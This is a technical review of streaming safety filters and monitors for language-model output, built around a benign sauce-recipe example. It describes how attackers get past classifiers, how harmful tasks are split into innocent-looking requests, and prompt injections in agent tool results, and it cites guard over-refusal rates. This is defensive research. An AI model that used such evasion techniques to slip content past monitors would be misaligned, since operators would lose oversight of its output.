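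The training labels came from replacing a message or phrase with neutral text, having the chatbot answer again, and measuring how much less unsafe a judge model rated the new answer. A drop of at least 0.40 counted as strong evidence. The labels therefore depend on what the chatbot did without the passage, which is closer to what matters than a filter's score.

Two people then marked the essential messages in 182 conversations without seeing MTAG-Probe's choices. The first column of figures covers the 117 conversations that both people judged at least partly unsafe, and gives the share in which a method selected at least one essential message from each person's list. The second column gives the share of all 182 conversations in which deleting 15% of the user's words changed the classifier's verdict from unsafe to safe.

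| Method | Agreed with both people | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 99.1% | 48.4% |
| Masking one message at a time | 70.9% | 36.8% |
| Random choice | 34.8% | 11.2% |
| List of risky words | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| Last user message only | not reported | 2.2% |

Masking one message at a time did much better than chance, but it missed at least one person's essential messages in almost three in ten conversations. Using the list of risky words did worse than choosing at random, so a filter can't find the harmful part just by looking for such words.

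The low figure of 2.2% for the last message is an unfair test of the rule that removes the newest sentence, because the classifier read complete conversations, many of which had probably become unsafe well before the end. A live filter would have acted earlier, when the newest text was more likely to be the cause.

Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the 15% of words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest and had the chatbot write its later replies again. Of the final replies that were originally unsafe, 84.3% became safe. Random deletion made 43% to 50% of them safe, depending on the judge, so much of the improvement comes from disrupting the conversation, whichever words are deleted.

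A change that improves detection can make a detector worse at finding the words behind its verdicts. Removing the part of MTAG-Probe that relates messages to one another raised its detection score from 94.5 to 97.5, but deleting the words it marked then changed only 17.0% of verdicts, down from 48.4%. Mei and colleagues argue that training one module for both sentence-level and token-level decisions gives it conflicting goals, so HiddenGuard has separate parts for the two. An operator should therefore test detection and removal separately.

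These results come mostly from synthetic conversations, and MTAG-Probe marks only the user's words. Nobody has shown that it could pick out S7 in an answer.

### Asking a model to mark the evidence

Marking harmful passages directly is an older idea. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 research competition on it, Toxic Spans Detection. HiddenGuard marks harmful tokens without a leave-one-out search. A filter could also ask a language model which sentences caused the flag.

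Subramanian and colleagues tried this with the models that had judged the conversations. The models ranked a correct message first in 83% of conversations with labelled evidence, close to MTAG-Probe's 85%. But they also marked evidence in 94.7% of conversations without any labelled evidence, compared with 28.7% for MTAG-Probe. Even MTAG-Probe marked evidence in 42.2% of a separate set of harmless conversations written to resemble unsafe ones. If a filter asks a model to pick out the harmful sentence after a false alarm, the model will often pick one, and the filter will delete harmless text.

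*CANS* (2026), a paper about steering language models through individual neurons, uses a prompt that gives a model an answer with a fixed label. The model must mark one passage in the answer and classify it as a toxic cue, context or non-toxic content. A marked passage is therefore not always harmful, and the instructions specify that a contextual passage doesn't establish toxicity by itself. The model must also check that its start and end positions reproduce the passage exactly, which would stop a redaction program from cutting in the wrong place.

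Under this scheme, S3 would be a cue and S7 context. The distinction is useful for an audit log because readers wouldn't conclude that advice about warming soft ingredients is dangerous. But the prompt asks for only one passage, and the recipe has four.

Harmful sentences are also harder to find in longer texts, where harmless text dilutes them, although the models in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* were still fairly good at adjusting their estimates of how much of a text was harmful. The test texts mixed unrelated sentences from existing collections, so the harmful ones may have been easier to find than harmful steps in a continuous explanation.

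### Flagging harm at the right moment

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether monitors can tell when a task becomes harmful. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and web search to carry out tasks.

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Tasks split into ordinary-looking requests, with harmless counterparts | 1,165 |
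| Harmful split-up tasks with unrelated harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
| Copies of harmful split-up tasks in which the agent refuses partway | 1,644 |
| Tasks in which a tool result contains a malicious instruction | 2,828 |

Each harmful transcript has a labelled interval, which Pramod and colleagues call the harm window. It has nothing to do with the sliding windows above. It runs from E, the agent's first commitment to a harmful action, to O_exec, the tool call that carries out the overall goal. If t* is the position of the monitor's first flag, the transcript earns

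1 if E ≤ t* ≤ O_exec, and 0 otherwise

In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag on the draft is early, one between messages 25 and 68 is on time, and one at message 71 is late. The median on-time interval is ten messages for split-up tasks and two for malicious instructions in tool results.

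Of the 17 monitor configurations, 14 are prompts for general language models, one is Qwen3Guard, and two are Llama Guard 4 with different policy lists. The table shows four of the prompts with Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC is the chance that a harmful transcript scores higher than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The percentages use thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor rates | Split-up tasks: AUC | Split-up tasks: flagged | Split-up tasks: on time | Malicious tool results: AUC | Malicious tool results: on time |
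|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 62.4% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | no usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, read in context | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotes taken from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 90.0% |

The monitor with the highest AUC on split-up tasks was the worst of the four at timing. It flagged 95.6% of harmful transcripts, but only 16.6% on time. The monitor that first collects quotes as evidence and then rates them had the best timing. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the best prompt reached 53.8%. Mixing in harmless requests changed Gemma's on-time rates by a few percentage points.

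Even these figures are optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test transcripts. When they set the threshold on separate harmless transcripts, the quote-based monitor flagged 37.8% of split-up tasks on time, 52.0% early and 1.9% late, and missed 8.3%. The monitor that rates overall intent was on time for 3.8%.

The early flags are often reasonable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 flagged preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, which their labelling rules count as coming before the harm. Two flagged actions that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the quote-based monitor's on-time rate from 49.5% to 63.3%. Some of the poor timing therefore comes from disagreement about where harm starts. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model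 assigned them and a model from another company chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts.

In the copies where the agent refused at the first harmful action, the monitor that rates overall intent still flagged about 95% of them and gave the refusal itself an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. If a classifier treated "I can't share the recipe" the same way, removing that sentence might lower the score most, and the filter would then delete the refusal and keep the cooking steps.

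A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' continuations and tool results, so scores could differ on real transcripts. The benchmark also tests how well monitors locate messages in agent transcripts, not sentences in an answer, so its percentages can't predict how often a filter would choose the right sentence. Its task is easier in that any message in an interval of about ten counts as correct, but harder in that a monitor has many chances to flag too early in a transcript of 30 or 40 messages, while a flagged window has already narrowed the search to six sentences. An agent monitor can also stop the task as soon as it raises a flag, whereas a filter that correctly picks out S7 still has to decide what to do about S4, S5 and S8.

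## Checking everything written so far

A prefix check avoids the length limit of a window. When the model finishes S8, the filter reads S1 to S8, which includes all four steps of the Old Quay method no matter how much filler is between them.

Prefix checks have drawbacks too. Harmless text dilutes a short harmful passage, as in a wide window, but in a prefix the dilution grows with every sentence. A harmful sentence also stays in every later prefix, so a filter that flags the text at S3 will probably flag it again at S4 and S5. Most prefix filters therefore end the answer at the first flag. A filter that redacts must replace S3 with the marker before it checks again.

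### Why rereading can be cheap

Rereading a prefix mostly repeats earlier work. When a classifier reads from left to right, the numbers it computes for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding S5 doesn't change the numbers for S1 to S4. The program can store those numbers in a key-value cache and process only the new sentence. It still has to use all the stored numbers for each new token, so the work per token rises slowly with the length of the text, and the cache takes up memory.

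With a cache, a prefix check can take less compute than a sliding-window check. A sliding-window filter with W = 6 and S = 2 reads each sentence about three times. When the window moves to S3 to S8, the filter can't simply reuse the stored numbers, because they also depend on S1 and S2, which are no longer in the window.

Redaction reduces the saving because, when a marker replaces S3, the stored numbers for all the text after S3 are out of date. This hardly matters if the filter removes S3 as soon as the sentence ends, but it matters more if a later check makes the filter remove an early sentence.

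Some classifiers can't use a cache this way. In encoder models such as ModernBERT, the values computed for each token depend on the text both before and after it, so adding a sentence changes the values for the whole answer. Li and colleagues note that running a classifier built for finished text at every step re-encodes the same words each time. Cunningham and colleagues, whose classifier also reads the request, say continuous checks are computationally practical because of caching.

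### SentGuard

SentGuard, from June 2026, checks everything written so far at the end of every sentence. Yu and colleagues built it from a language model with four billion parameters, which they trained to write "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by a short explanation. The verdict comes first so that the filter can act on it immediately. In the main tests, "uncertain" counts as unsafe.

SentGuard's "sentences" are often only parts of sentences. Its splitter cuts at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and it makes no exception for abbreviations or decimals. It would split S1 before "while a counterfeit". The pieces average about ten tokens, so an answer that SentGuard flags "within two sentences" has usually reached about 20 tokens.

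#### Training on partial answers

Yu and colleagues trained the model first on complete conversations and then on a mixture of complete and partial ones. Their dataset, StreamSafe, has about 8,900 complete conversations and 52,600 partial ones. Each unsafe answer has an annotation marking the first sentence with unsafe evidence. The program labels two prefixes as safe, one that ends just before that sentence and one that is shorter. It labels the prefixes ending at each of the next three pieces as unsafe, along with the complete answer.

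In the sauce answer, S3 is the first sentence with open evidence of harm. The safe examples would end partway through S1 and at S2, and the unsafe ones at S3, S4, S5 and S10. The model would learn not to flag S1 and S2, even though the answer later turns harmful.

This scheme requires annotators to choose the sentence at which the answer becomes unsafe. If the model had never written S3, the choice would be much harder. S4 is ordinary advice, the method is complete only at S8, and reasonable annotators might pick S5, S7 or S8. The "uncertain" label would suit the sentences in between, but annotators would still have to agree on where it begins.

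Training on partial answers raised the share of unsafe WildGuardTest answers flagged after one piece from 53.9% to 83.5%. Yu and colleagues argue that this isn't just the effect of a lower threshold, because the improvement persists at later pieces. But a lower threshold would also raise detection there, and the comparison doesn't include false alarms. Model size mattered much less. Versions built on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters gave nearly the same results on StreamSafe.

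#### Results

The table gives averages over five test collections. The last column counts a safe answer if the guard flagged it at any point.

| Guard | Unsafe answers flagged after one piece | Within two pieces | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 80.1% | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard | 74.5% | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, whole-answer version | 69.7% | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 55.0% | 69.6% | 9.3% |
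| GPT-5.5 with a prompt | 54.2% | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.9% | 58.1% | 11.5% |

One of the five collections is StreamSafe's own test set, which comes from the same sources as SentGuard's training data. On the other four, SentGuard flags 90.7% of unsafe answers within two pieces and 8.1% of safe ones, while the streaming Qwen3Guard flags 77.8% and 8.5%. SentGuard still detects many more unsafe answers, but its false alarm rate is no longer much lower than Qwen3Guard's.

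SentGuard's strength is reading partial text. On complete answers, its average F1 is 88.7, barely above the whole-answer Qwen3Guard (88.5) and WildGuard (88.3).

### Guards that score every token

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard adds two output layers to a language model, one for the user's request and one for the answer. The answer layer classifies each new token using the request and everything before that token, so the guard runs a prefix check at every token.

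To train Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team needed to know where each unsafe answer became unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two conditions a token must meet to be marked as that point. First, when several language models continue the answer from that token, at least 85% of the continuations must be unsafe or controversial. Second, a large model must classify the text so far as unsafe, without guessing what comes next. The second condition is necessary because some models will write harmful continuations of almost any opening.

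The first token that meets both conditions is the boundary, and every token from there on gets the same label as the whole answer. If the boundary falls in S3, the advice about bottle caps in S10 gets the unsafe label too. The guard therefore learns when to stop an answer, which does little to help a filter choose which sentences to remove.

#### Forecasting the rest of the answer

StreamGuard, the system of Kavumba and colleagues, doesn't require the text so far to be unsafe. It predicts how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. For each training prefix, language models write M continuations, and a safety classifier scores each completed answer. The target is the average

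v = (o₁ + … + o_M) / M

where oₘ is the score of the m-th completed answer. The main version uses 16 continuations, four from each of four models.

Suppose each continuation of the sauce answer scores 1 if it reveals part of the recipe and 0 if it doesn't. If two of the 16 continuations after S2 reveal something, the target there is 0.125. After "The secret ingredient in Old Quay sauce is", 14 of 16 might reveal something, which would make the target 0.875. The filter could then stop the answer before "black garlic" appears.

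Forecasting could also help with an assembled procedure. Once the model has written S4 and S5, many continuations may include the blending and the jar, so the forecast could rise before the method is complete. But it might rise just as much for onion chutney if the guard didn't take the request into account.

In the timing test described earlier, the comparable Qwen3Guard did slightly worse than StreamGuard. It was on time for 89.9% of the unsafe answers, compared with 92.6% for StreamGuard, and missed 7.9%, compared with 4.9%. StreamGuard's result depends partly on how the 16 scores are combined. Training on the highest score instead of the average raised the on-time rate to 95.1%, but also raised false alarms on harmless answers from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training on the lowest score reduced the on-time rate to 82.5% and false alarms to 4.1%.

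#### Linking token scores to the whole answer

The Streaming Content Monitor of Li and colleagues also scores each token in the context of the request and the earlier text. During training, another output layer scores the complete answer, and an extra term links the two layers. If c is the score of the complete answer and m is the highest token score, training tries to bring

1 − c + c · m

close to 1. With c = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the value is only 0.28, and with m = 0.9 it is 0.91. If the complete answer looks harmful, the monitor therefore has to raise the score of at least one token. Without this term, the average F1 for harmful and harmless answers fell from 97.5 to 96.1 in the largest model and from 97.9 to 92.5 in a smaller one.

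This would work well for the sauce recipe, because the monitor could raise its score at "jar" in S8, where the method becomes complete. But the training data probably contains few such cases, because Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if a language model had labelled at least one of its sentences harmful. A procedure that is harmful only as a whole might have no such sentence.

### What an early flag shows

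Suppose a user asks how to make Old Quay sauce and the model begins "Sure, here is the recipe". A guard can correctly flag the answer at that point, before any steps appear. This shows that the guard can tell a compliant answer from a refusal, but not that it would detect the method in S4, S5, S7 and S8 after an opening about counterfeits.

The figures for detection within two sentences don't separate these abilities. Yu and colleagues count any flag among the first two pieces as a success, even if no harm has appeared by then. Their false-alarm rate prevents a guard from scoring well by flagging everything, but a guard can keep false alarms low by recognising how safe answers begin. StreamSafe pairs safe and unsafe answers to similar requests, and some of the safe ones are refusals, which are usually recognisable from their first few words.

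The timing test has the same problem. Kavumba and colleagues note that the sentence marked as unsafe comes first in 91% of the test answers. Since all the answers are unsafe, a program that flagged every one immediately would always be on time. Only the separate test on harmless answers would reveal its false alarms.

Li and colleagues' monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of tokens and over 80% within the first 30%, although the harmful words were spread roughly evenly. In their data, harmful answers to harmful prompts average about 416 words, of which 136 are labeled harmful, so the first tenth of such an answer would contain about 14 harmful words. The monitor therefore often has real evidence when it stops an answer this early, but about nine-tenths of the harmful words are still to come.

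The monitor also responds to words that mark a change of direction. In one example, an answer begins with a warning against poaching and then, after "However", introduces a guide for people who intend to do it anyway. Recognising that turn is useful, but the monitor is detecting the announcement of a guide, and the sauce answer contains no such announcement.

#### Guards that stop too soon

*NExT-Guard* compares where each guard stopped with the first token that annotators marked as explicitly risky in each of 300 answers. Both the streaming Qwen3Guard and the monitor of Li and colleagues stopped near the beginning of answers more often than the annotators' marks justified. The paper attributes this to keywords that trigger the guards before unsafe content appears.

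The paper's own method needs no labels for individual tokens. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states of a guard built for complete answers into many separate features. It keeps the features, typically 32, that best distinguish unsafe texts from safe ones and adds up their weighted activity at each token. Its stopping points were closer to the human marks.

That comparison is between overall distributions, so early stops in some answers could cancel out late stops in others. The researchers also chose answers whose unsafe parts were easy to locate, which leaves out most assembled procedures. The method's average F1 on answers was 84.3, against 77.0 for the best earlier streaming guard, but almost all of that gain came from one of three collections. The method did slightly better on one of the other two and worse on the other.

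Stopping an answer early is a mistake only if the answer would have stayed harmless. If it was going to become harmful, the user loses only a harmless opening, and a forecasting guard is supposed to stop it there.

*FreoStream* measures this with four collections of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. With GPT-4o writing the answers, the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard caused refusals for 28.4% of the questions and the largest for 11.4%. When known attacks were used to obtain harmful answers, the smallest guard failed to stop 17.2% of attempts and the largest 24.0%. A guard can therefore stop some answers too early and miss others completely.

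The proposed remedy is to run a second check whenever the guard flags a token. A copy of the model with extra training writes a short forecast of the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole answer and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The filter blocks the answer only if the copy also classifies it as unsafe. For example, after "Counterfeiters refill used bottles", the copy might correctly predict that advice for buyers will follow.

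The new method reduced refusals from 28.4% to 7.2% for the smallest guard, while a version without the forecast stayed at 28.7%. Successful attacks fell from 17.2% to 12.5%, but that improvement came from retraining the guard. The forecast runs only after the guard flags something, so it can't catch a recipe that the guard missed. The gain for the largest guard is harder to judge because the paper gives two different average refusal rates without the new method, 11.4% and 16.7%.

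#### A better test for assembled procedures

Testing a guard on the request alone would make its early detections easier to interpret. If it flagged nearly as many answers from the request alone as after the first sentence, its early flags would reveal little about how well it reads answers. *FreoStream* reports that with the whole-answer Qwen3Guard, 55.7% of attacks succeeded when the guard read only the request, compared with 30.3% when it also read the complete answer.

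An operator could test this more directly with the sauce text by deleting S3 and then making versions in which unrelated cookery tips replace one, two, three or all four steps, while keeping the request and the opening the same. A guard that tracks the method should give higher scores as more of the real steps accumulate, and should flag the full version at about S7 or S8. If it flags every version at S1, it is reacting to the request or the opening.

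### Reading the answer with the request

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and testers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless when read alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It reads the request, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, and evaluates each batch together with the request and the earlier text. The request also helps it tell the Old Quay method from advice on chutney, especially after the filter has removed S3.

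The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took a classifier they had trained for requests, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the answer as well. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair because a larger model was reading the answers.

#### Two stages

To reduce computation, a smaller classifier checks every exchange first and sends only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which makes the final decision. Because a flag from the smaller classifier doesn't by itself cause a refusal, its threshold can be low enough to flag about 10% of traffic.

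The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. If checking an exchange with the large one takes 1 unit, the two-stage system averages 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Together with newer models and other efficiency improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. The weakness of any such arrangement is that the large classifier never reads what the small one passes, so it can catch a recipe that builds up slowly only if the small one flags the exchange first.

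The first stage of the final version needs almost no extra computation because it uses a probe, which reads hidden states that the answering model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on a language model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

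The probe sends an exchange to the larger classifier if its score passes a threshold. The filter then combines the two raw scores as

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Combining the probe with the classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed more closely, so combining them helped less. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

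#### Vulnerabilities, cost and refusals

Paid testers tried to obtain answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The cost column compares the computation each system adds with that of the earlier system.

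| System | Vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is very large, but the evidence on vulnerabilities comes from only a few discoveries. If the exchange classifier were no better than the earlier system, testers would be expected to find about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five, assuming that discoveries are independent. The equivalent chance for the final system is about one in nine. The systems also protected different models, and the testers' questions and rewards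 changed during the project.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail. Experts outside the paid programme did find attacks that worked broadly against the two-stage system without the probe, but doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original version of Constitutional Classifiers. But they report a rate of only 0.073% for the earlier system when they ran it for this comparison, which makes the improvement much smaller. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier alone.

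These tests are still more relevant to assembled procedures than a count of early flags, because the graders compared the detail in the complete answer with a list of what a useful answer would contain. An answer that spread a method over many ordinary-looking sentences would therefore count against the filter. The published figures don't show how many of the attacks took that form.

### Averaging scores and rereading text

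The probe produces a raw score z at every token, which converts to a value between 0 and 1 as 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens each have a raw score of −4 and one alarming token has +8. That token alone would score almost 1, but the average raw score is −3.25, which converts to 0.04. If all 16 tokens had a raw score of 2, the average would convert to 0.88. The probe therefore reacts more to steady evidence than to a single token.

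In use, a running average replaces the fixed group of 16. After each token, the program updates it as

aₜ = (1 − β) · aₜ₋₁ + β · zₜ

where β sets how quickly old scores lose influence. The program has to store only one number, whereas a fixed group requires the last 16.

This averaging differs from a sliding window of text. A text window gives a classifier several sentences at once, so it can connect the onions in S4 with the jar in S8. Averaging only combines scores that already exist. The ends of S4 and S8 are nearly 60 words apart, so no group of 16 tokens covers both.

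The probe may still detect the recipe because the hidden states reflect the request and all the earlier text, but it could do so without averaging.

Averaging can also delay an alarm. If 13 tokens each had a raw score of −4 and the three tokens of "black garlic" then each scored +8, the average would be −1.75, or 0.15 after conversion. The alarm would then go off only if the scores stayed high after the secret had appeared. They may well stay high, since later hidden states still reflect the secret, but by then the model has written a few more words.

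Cunningham and colleagues also changed how training treats the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange. The label applies to the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score even at S1. They instead weight the error at each position in proportion to e raised to the averaged score, so a position at +3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one at −4. Low scores at S1 and S2 then add almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. In tests on stored attacks, the probe worked best with both the averaging and the weighting.

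### Requests spread over a conversation

A user could ask about onions, vinegar, blending and storage in four messages. Each answer would contain one step, so a filter that checks each answer on its own would never process the whole method at once.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) extends prefix checking from one answer to the whole conversation. Whenever a new request arrives, a small language model reads it with the earlier ones and judges their overall purpose. With a carefully written prompt, this monitor stopped 93% of the harmful tasks that the researchers had split into ordinary-looking parts. It did better than o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in the same role, and it still worked when the researchers mixed in unrelated requests.

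Such a monitor has to judge purpose, which is harder than recognising a complete recipe, because people who ask a series of related questions usually have a harmless reason. The later benchmark by Pramod and colleagues suggests that timing is difficult too, since monitors detected most split-up tasks but often flagged them too early.

### Permitted answers that add up

Even a monitor that checks whole conversations can check only the ones it receives. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a person can combine permitted answers into something the filter would have blocked. The person does this outside the system, so the filter never receives the forbidden text.

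The sauce recipe shows why a better classifier wouldn't solve this. Suppose four strangers each ask one cooking question, and a competitor of the sauce company asks the same four questions in separate conversations. A filter that classifies each exchange alone must make the same decisions in both cases, because the requests and answers are the same. To keep the method from the competitor, it would have to refuse at least one of the strangers.

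*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument by measuring how much a set of answers helps someone infer forbidden information, even if no answer states it. The paper proves that a defence which limits this leakage must also lose some usefulness. For the sauce company, a strict limit would mean refusing ordinary questions about onions.

An operator can extend the check to a user's whole history, but the competitor can open another account, use another company's model or buy a cookery book. A filter that checks each answer separately can at best ensure that no single answer reveals the method. That is still useful, because someone who has to collect the parts must know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers.

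The 2023 paper recommends treating this as a computer security problem, where controlling access matters as much as inspecting output. The sauce company could start by not giving its chatbot the recipe, since a model that has never had it can't pick the four right tips out of thousands.

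## Holding text back until it has been checked

When the model finishes S8, the filter can score S3 to S8 together and detect the Old Quay method. But a chatbot that streams its answer may already have displayed S4, S5 and S7. Each of these sentences passed when scored alone, and the earlier windows passed too, so the filter would not have withheld them before S8 completed the recipe.

A holdback buffer keeps generated text from the user until the text has been checked. When the filter flags a window, a longer buffer lets it remove more sentences before the user sees them, but the user waits longer for the answer to begin.

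### Three release policies

Suppose W = 6 and S = 1, and the filter first flags the window S3 to S8. The times in the table assume sentences of ten tokens, a model that writes 80 tokens a second, and checks that take 36 milliseconds (ms).

| Policy | S1 is complete on the screen after | What the user has when the filter flags S3 to S8 | What the filter can still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show first, withdraw later | 0.13 s | S1 to S8, unless the filter has already withdrawn S3 | nothing already written |
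| Hold one sentence | 0.16 s | S1, S2 and S4 to S7 | S8 |
| Hold each sentence until every window containing it has passed | 0.79 s | S1 and S2 | S4 to S8 |

Holding back one sentence is enough to stop a secret stated outright, such as S3, because the filter can detect it as soon as the sentence ends. It does little to protect the method, because the filter can still remove S8 but the user already knows about the onions, the vinegar and the warming before blending.

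If the filter holds each sentence until it has checked every window containing it, no sentence from a flagged window can have reached the user. The filter can then remove any of S4 to S8. This guarantee covers only procedures that fit in one window. It also weakens if the filter closes the gap after removing a sentence, because the next window may then include a sentence that the user already has.

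A filter that checks prefixes can't use this policy and still stream. Every later prefix contains S1, so the user wouldn't receive S1 until the answer was complete. A streaming prefix filter therefore has to release text that a later check may flag.

### Checking while the model writes

Yu and colleagues' prefix filter, SentGuard, holds back one piece of text at a time and checks it while the model writes the next. They estimated the delay by replaying answers from their test sets at different writing speeds. The average answer had 16 pieces of about ten tokens, and a check took 36 ms on average. The table shows how much time each arrangement adds to an answer that the filter doesn't stop.

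| Arrangement | Added at 20 to 160 tokens a second | Added at 320 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| One check after the last token | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Model pauses during every check | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| Model writes the next piece during each check | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

The 576 ms is 16 checks of 36 ms each. When checking and writing overlap, only the last check adds time, provided the model takes longer to write a piece than the guard takes to check one. At 160 tokens a second, ten tokens take 62.5 ms, so the guard keeps up. At 320 tokens a second, they take 31.25 ms, so the guard falls another 4.75 ms behind with each piece. For 16 equal pieces, that would add 36 + 15 × 4.75 = 107 ms, close to the simulated figure.

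A single check at the end adds as little time as overlapping checks do at normal speeds, but the user sees nothing until the model has finished. For a 160-token answer generated at 80 tokens a second, that wait is two seconds.

These results depend on a fast guard. Microsoft tells Foundry customers to expect guardrails to add about 50 to 100 ms at each stage where they run, such as the user's request or the model's answer. If checking each ten-token piece took 100 ms, the guard would fall behind at any speed above 100 tokens a second. At 160 tokens a second, it would fall another 37.5 ms behind with each piece after the first, so the delay at the sixteenth piece would be 100 + 15 × 37.5, or about 663 ms. Longer pieces would reduce the delay because the guard would run fewer checks.

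### Waiting for a full window

With S = 1, the last window containing a sentence starts at that sentence and ends W − 1 sentences later. If each sentence has n tokens and the model writes v tokens a second, the extra wait is

(W − 1) × n / v

With a window of six sentences (W = 6), 10 tokens per sentence (n = 10) and 80 tokens a second (v = 80), waiting for five more sentences takes 5 × 10 / 80 = 0.625 seconds, not counting checking time. The wait is 2.5 seconds at 20 tokens a second and 0.31 seconds at 160. Sentences S4 to S8 average about 16 tokens, and at that length the wait at 80 tokens a second would be about one second. A longer stride hardly helps. With S = 2, half the sentences wait for four more sentences and the other half still wait for five.

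The user notices this delay mostly at the start. After S1 appears, the other sentences follow at the model's normal speed, five sentences behind what the model is writing. When the model stops, one last check clears everything still in the buffer, so the complete answer is only one check late, as it is when the filter holds a single sentence.

A flag adds delay because the text must be checked five more times, leaving out each of S4 to S8 in turn. These checks take 180 ms if they run one after another, not counting any re-checking.

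### Services that can show text before checking it

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has a `stream_first` setting that is on by default. According to NVIDIA, the program then sends the user each chunk before checking it. If a chunk fails the check, the program sends an error message and ends the stream. The default chunk is longer than the sauce answer, so the whole recipe could be on the screen before the first check began.

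Checking each chunk keeps unsafe text from users only if the developer turns `stream_first` off. NVIDIA's article on streaming claims that the checks provide this protection, but its example leaves the setting on. Elsewhere, the article acknowledges that objectionable text may already have been sent to users and makes the application responsible for handling it.

With the setting off, the user gets nothing until a chunk has filled and passed its check. At 80 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk takes 2.5 seconds to fill, and the 300-token chunk in NVIDIA's safety-first example takes 3.75 seconds. Both waits are longer than the 0.79 seconds for a six-sentence window because NeMo checks much less often.

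Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock have the opposite default. Both hold text until it has passed, and customers can choose a faster mode.

| Service | Default | Faster mode | After a late flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | holds text and releases it in checked chunks | sends each token immediately | ends the stream; the application has to remove displayed text |
| Amazon Bedrock | holds one or more chunks until their scan is complete | sends each chunk immediately | blocks later chunks |

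In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the faster mode, called Asynchronous Filter, as a preview for approved customers. By April 2026, *Content streaming* listed it as available to everyone. Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the faster mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, if the application can remove text the user has already received.

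Microsoft guarantees that a flag in the faster mode will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is longer than the entire sauce answer, at just over 700 characters. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the flag covers characters 65 to 1,056. The application had therefore received about 990 characters of flagged text before the stream ended. AWS gives no comparable limit in its guide to Bedrock's asynchronous mode.

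Azure also reports how far checking has progressed, in a value called `check_offset`. An application could build its own buffer and display only text before that position. But Microsoft defines the value as a limit only on where later reports can end, so a later flag could begin before that position and cover text the application has already released. The window from S3 to S8 similarly covers sentences that passed earlier checks.

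### Taking text off the screen

Alibaba Cloud tells developers that when its filter detects a threat, the application should stop the model immediately, then withdraw the harmful text already on the screen or replace it with a prepared response. Developers need such a procedure even if they check every segment before displaying it, because a later segment can reveal that an earlier one was a step in something harmful.

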